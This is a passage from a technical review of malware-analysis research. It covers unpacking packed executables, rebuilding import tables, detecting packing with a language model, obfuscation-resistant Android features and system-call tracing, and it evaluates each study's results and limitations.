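The copied code may still contain calls to bare addresses, because packers often remove the import table and link the functions themselves. To identify a function, Eureka adds its known offset within a library to the address where the library normally loads. In one version of Windows XP, for example, KERNEL32.DLL loaded at 0x7C800000 and the function GetProcessId was at offset 0x60C75, so a call to 0x7C860C75 was a call to GetProcessId. If the program loaded the library elsewhere, Eureka can find the location from the system calls it recorded. Later versions of Windows routinely vary these addresses, so a fixed table of addresses is no longer enough.

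Sharif and colleagues packed the Windows program Notepad with 15 packers, and Eureka restored the code for 13 of them. For nine of those, it also identified at least 97% of the API calls whose targets the disassembler could not name. It identified 64% for Armadillo and at most 2% for ExeCryptor, FSG and Morphine, so restoring a program's code does not guarantee that its calls can be recovered. However, a single packed copy of Notepad is a weak test of a packer. On real malware packed with FSG, Eureka identified 94% of such calls, compared with none in the Notepad test.

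Eureka's success rate also depended heavily on the collection. It unpacked 470 of 481 malicious files from spam, but only 228 of 435 from a honeynet, a network of decoy computers. Most of the difference came from the protection product Themida, which had been used on 178 of the honeynet files and left Eureka with altered copies of the programs.

### Rebuilding import tables

Some packers disguise the path from a call to its target. In one program packed with Obsidium, execution passed through as many as 39,322 branches before reaching the library function. *Obfuscation-Resilient Executable Payload Extraction From Packed Malware* (Cheng, Ming and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool, API-Xray, that follows such paths.

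API-Xray starts with a copy of memory taken just before the original program starts. It finds every place that might call a library function and executes each one separately, without the arguments the function normally receives. The processor records the branches and interrupts execution when it enters a library. API-Xray then identifies the function containing the address that execution reached and adds its name to a new import table. Because it tries every possible call, it can recover functions that the program would not use in an ordinary run.

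The researchers tested this on Zeus, malware that steals financial data and imports 348 functions. They packed it with UPX and 12 packers that disguise calls. The table shows how many functions API-Xray and three earlier methods recovered from five of the packed versions.

| Packer | Matching addresses statically | Recording one run | Combining the two | API-Xray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPX | 348 | 56 | 348 | 348 |
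| tElock | 213 | 56 | 235 | 348 |
| ASProtect | 178 | 32 | 202 | 348 |
| Obsidium | 0 | 15 | 15 | 348 |
| Themida | 0 | 0 | 0 | 348 |

Recording one run of Zeus found at most 56 functions because Zeus called only that many in that run. The gap is large even for UPX, which does not disguise calls.

An antivirus company also used API-Xray between July and December 2019. Among 341,269 packed malicious files, 177,119 disguised their API calls, and API-Xray rebuilt the import tables of 174,285 of these (98.4%). Cheng and colleagues did not have the original programs, so they counted a table as complete if every call had a name. Most of the failures involved libraries missing from the test computers.

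Rebuilding the import tables seems to help detection. Cheng and colleagues selected 7,514 files that fewer than 10% of the scanners on VirusTotal detected after ordinary unpacking. With rebuilt imports, an average of 22 more scanners detected each file. In one case, restoring 63 function names raised the number of detections from 2 to 33. The names may not explain the whole increase, because rebuilding also turns a broken file into one that can run, and some scanners may have run it. Cheng and colleagues don't report a matching test on benign programs, so the effect on false alarms is unknown.

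Processing a test file took about 14 to 44 seconds on a laptop, which is practical for checking a suspicious file but slow for scanning every file on a computer.

Cheng and colleagues say the technique would also work on Linux. But API-Xray cannot identify functions that a program carries in its own code, and most of the Linux malware in the collections described earlier is statically linked. Rebuilding imports offers little for those files. A defender would have to unpack the program and then infer its system-call numbers with methods like B-Side's. Unpacking may be the easier step, since Cozzi and colleagues recovered nearly all of their packed Linux programs. No published experiment appears to have measured the two steps together.

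### Detecting packing first

Because unpacking takes a lot of computing resources, a scanner needs a quick way to decide which files require it. A common method is to measure entropy, but some packers encode their data so that its entropy stays low. *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative called Pack-ALM.

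Pack-ALM disassembles the file from start to end, including parts that are not code. Compressed or encrypted data produces "instructions" that make little sense, such as one that refers to an address far outside the program's memory. Before passing the instructions to the model, the tool replaces most numbers with labels that indicate, for example, whether an address is plausible.

The researchers first trained a language model on about 236 million instructions from unpacked programs, hiding or replacing parts of instructions for the model to predict. They then trained it to label each region as real instructions, ordinary data or packed data. A separate classifier uses these labels to decide whether the whole program is packed.

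| Method | Unpacked programs called packed | Standard packed programs missed | Low-entropy packed programs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack-ALM | 0.30% | 0.95% | 4.68% |
| Detect It Easy (packer signatures) | 0% | 12.37% | 99.04% |
| PackGenome (packer signatures) | 0% | 31.04% | 96.49% |
| Entropy of at least 7 | 17.26% | 23.65% | 99.97% |

The entropy rule was bound to do badly in the last column because the test deliberately used low-entropy files. Pack-ALM's advantage on standard packers is more informative, especially as none of the packers in the test were in its training data. But the unpacked programs were all benign and the low-entropy packed ones were all malicious, so the test does not show how Pack-ALM handles unpacked malware. The results also depend on the final classifier. With a different one, Pack-ALM classified 5.28% of the unpacked programs as packed. The model covers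 only x86 programs, and Li and colleagues leave ARM, which many devices targeted by Linux malware use, to future work.

These error rates are for detecting packing, not malware. In an invented example, a scanner examines 99,000 benign files, 10% of them packed, and 1,000 malicious files, 90% of them packed. A perfect packing detector would flag 9,900 benign files and 900 malicious ones. If the scanner treated every packed file as malware, only about 8% of its detections would be correct.

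Packing detection is more useful for deciding what to do next. Pack-ALM would send few unpacked programs to be unpacked, whereas the entropy rule would send about one in six. Missing a packed file is more serious, because an extractor might pass the unpacking routine's calls to the classifier as if they were the program's own. Pack-ALM's labels also show where the packed data is, so an extractor could use them to flag its list of calls as incomplete.

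### Features that obfuscation leaves or adds

*DroidSieve* (Suarez-Tangil, Dash and colleagues, 2017) describes an Android malware detector that uses many kinds of features so that it can still classify an app when its calls are hidden. The detector combines API calls with permissions, signing certificates, signs that one file is hidden inside another, and signs of obfuscation such as reflection.

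The researchers measured how common these features were in 1,260 malicious apps and in versions of them obfuscated with techniques including renaming, reflection and encryption. The last column gives the figures for 8,041 benign apps supplied by McAfee.

| Feature | Original malware | Obfuscated malware | Benign apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to text-message functions | 20.79% | 0.00% | 5.63% |
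| Call that obtains the SIM serial number | 50.63% | 0.08% | 9.24% |
| Permission to read contacts | 36.27% | 38.8% | 22.93% |
| App file disguised with another extension | 23.89% | 24.13% | 1.41% |
| Reflection | 67.62% | 99.21% | 74.08% |

Obfuscation removed the two kinds of API call almost completely. The permissions remained because Android needs to read them, and the disguised files because the obfuscation did not alter them. Reflection became nearly universal, but it was more common in the benign apps than in the original malware, so it is not a reliable sign of malware by itself, though it can help a classifier in combination with other features.

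Individual API calls accordingly fell from six of the 30 most important features for the original malware to none for the obfuscated malware. DroidSieve also searches native code for instructions that make certain system calls, such as `ioctl`, but no system-call feature was in the top 30 for either group.

DroidSieve detected 92.38% of the obfuscated malware after training on the original malware and the benign apps. A classifier using Drebin's features, which include many network addresses and other strings, detected none. When the researchers trained both on a larger collection of unobfuscated malware, DroidSieve detected all the obfuscated apps and the Drebin-based classifier detected 11%.

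These results probably overstate how well DroidSieve would detect new obfuscated malware. Each obfuscated app was a copy of an app in the training data, so unchanged features could help the classifier recognise it. The tests also contained no benign apps, so they provide no false positive rate. In a separate test, with obfuscated malware in the training data, DroidSieve detected 99.02% of the obfuscated apps it had not seen and flagged no benign ones.

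That separate test has another weakness. The most important feature for the obfuscated malware was whether the app's certificate was created within a day of signing. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues interpret this as a sign that malware authors repackage apps with automated tools. But the feature was far less important for the original versions of the same apps. Android apps need a new signature after any change, so the classifier may have been detecting signatures added by the researchers who prepared the obfuscated collection.

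DroidSieve extracts an app's features quickly, in a median of 2.53 seconds. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could imitate benign apps, but they did not test this.

### Recording calls at run time

Running a program avoids many of the problems of static extraction. A dynamic tool can record a system call's number when the program makes the call, so it does not need to decode packed data or work out the number. Recording at the kernel can also catch activity that recording API calls would miss. Cheng and colleagues describe how a program can use its own copy of a library function, which their tool would miss, but the program must still make a system call if the function needs the kernel.

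However, the program has to run and reach its malicious code. Carrillo-Mondéjar and colleagues found that many Linux samples fail to run on emulated devices. A single run of Zeus used less than a sixth of its imported functions. Cheng and colleagues ran the 177,119 unpacked Windows files in three sandboxes. At least one sandbox labelled 149,488 of them malicious, but all three labelled only 95,421 malicious, so the verdict on roughly 54,000 files depended on which sandbox a defender used.

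Another 24,797 files had complete import tables but showed no malicious behaviour in any sandbox. Of these, 16,849 crashed, usually because the unpacking tool had misidentified where the original program began. Another 7,789 needed a trigger, such as a particular date, and 159 detected all three sandboxes. Deliberate evasion may be more common in files that are still packed, because unpacking removes many of the packer's checks.

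A recorded trace can also mislead a classifier. *Employing Program Semantics for Malware Detection* (Naval, Laxmi and colleagues, 2015) studies malware that makes irrelevant system calls while it runs. Its features start with the probability that one call follows another, calculated as in MaMaDroid but from recorded system calls. In the backup program's three-block run, sendto follows three of the four reads, so the probability is 3/4. If the program made a harmless call right after every read, the probability would fall to zero, but the program would still send the same data.

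Naval and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by focusing on certain paths through the graph of calls. In information theory, a small group of typical paths can carry nearly all the information in a random process. Their detector finds these paths and gives the classifier numerical measures of them instead of the call names. They report an accuracy of about 95% on Windows programs, and say that performance stayed consistent after they added thousands of unrelated calls to the malware's traces. Because they altered recorded traces, the result does not show how well the detector would work if an attacker who knew the method changed the program itself.

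Some malicious activity produces no distinctive system calls. Work that a program does entirely in its own memory may need no system calls, and a backup program can make the same calls as one that steals files. Malware can also divide its work among several processes that each look harmless, so a detector that examines each process separately could miss it. Naval and colleagues consider this tactic less practical for attackers, because it slows the malware down and the failure of one process can stop the rest.

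### Why static features can outperform dynamic ones

Researchers often describe dynamic analysis as more robust to obfuscation. This is true of extraction, since packing can hide every original call from a static extractor while leaving the calls at run time much the same. Static features still did better in the comparison by Dambra and colleagues, which measured how often a classifier was correct. The two positions are compatible because correctness also depends on what else the classifier receives and on whether the malware did anything revealing in the sandbox.

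Their static models could use other features when the imports were missing, but their dynamic models had no substitute when a trace lacked the relevant behaviour. This may also explain why combining the two added little. Dynamic features can help only with files that the static model misclassifies, and some of those files may also have uninformative traces.

A detector that uses only static call features lacks those alternatives, so it should not expect the same advantage over dynamic analysis.

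### AI and protected code

AI could help defenders recover the meaning of obfuscated code, but research has concentrated on other tasks. Du and colleagues surveyed 246 papers on AI-assisted analysis of compiled programs, published between 2015 and July 2026, and grouped them into 22 areas. They placed 41 papers under malware detection, 37 under sorting malware into families, and none under undoing deliberate code protection.

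The survey assigns each paper to one area according to its main task, so papers that address obfuscation as a secondary task may be listed under other areas. It also excludes Android bytecode and requires even the newest papers to have at least two citations. It lists only one paper on finding the targets of indirect calls, although several appeared in 2025 and 2026. The survey's count of zero is therefore evidence that the subject is neglected, but it doesn't prove that nobody has worked on it.

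Du and colleagues also point out that AI models usually work from the output of conventional tools, so errors in that output can affect the models' conclusions. If a disassembler recovers only an unpacking routine, a model given the disassembly has no original calls to interpret. An AI agent can do more, because it can choose its tools and try again. In 2025, Li and colleagues still considered large language models poorly suited to complex analysis of compiled programs. A year later, the agents that Yao and colleagues tested were good at finding indirect-call targets. But those tests used ordinary software, so they do not show how well an agent would recover calls from packed malware or from code that runs in a private instruction language.
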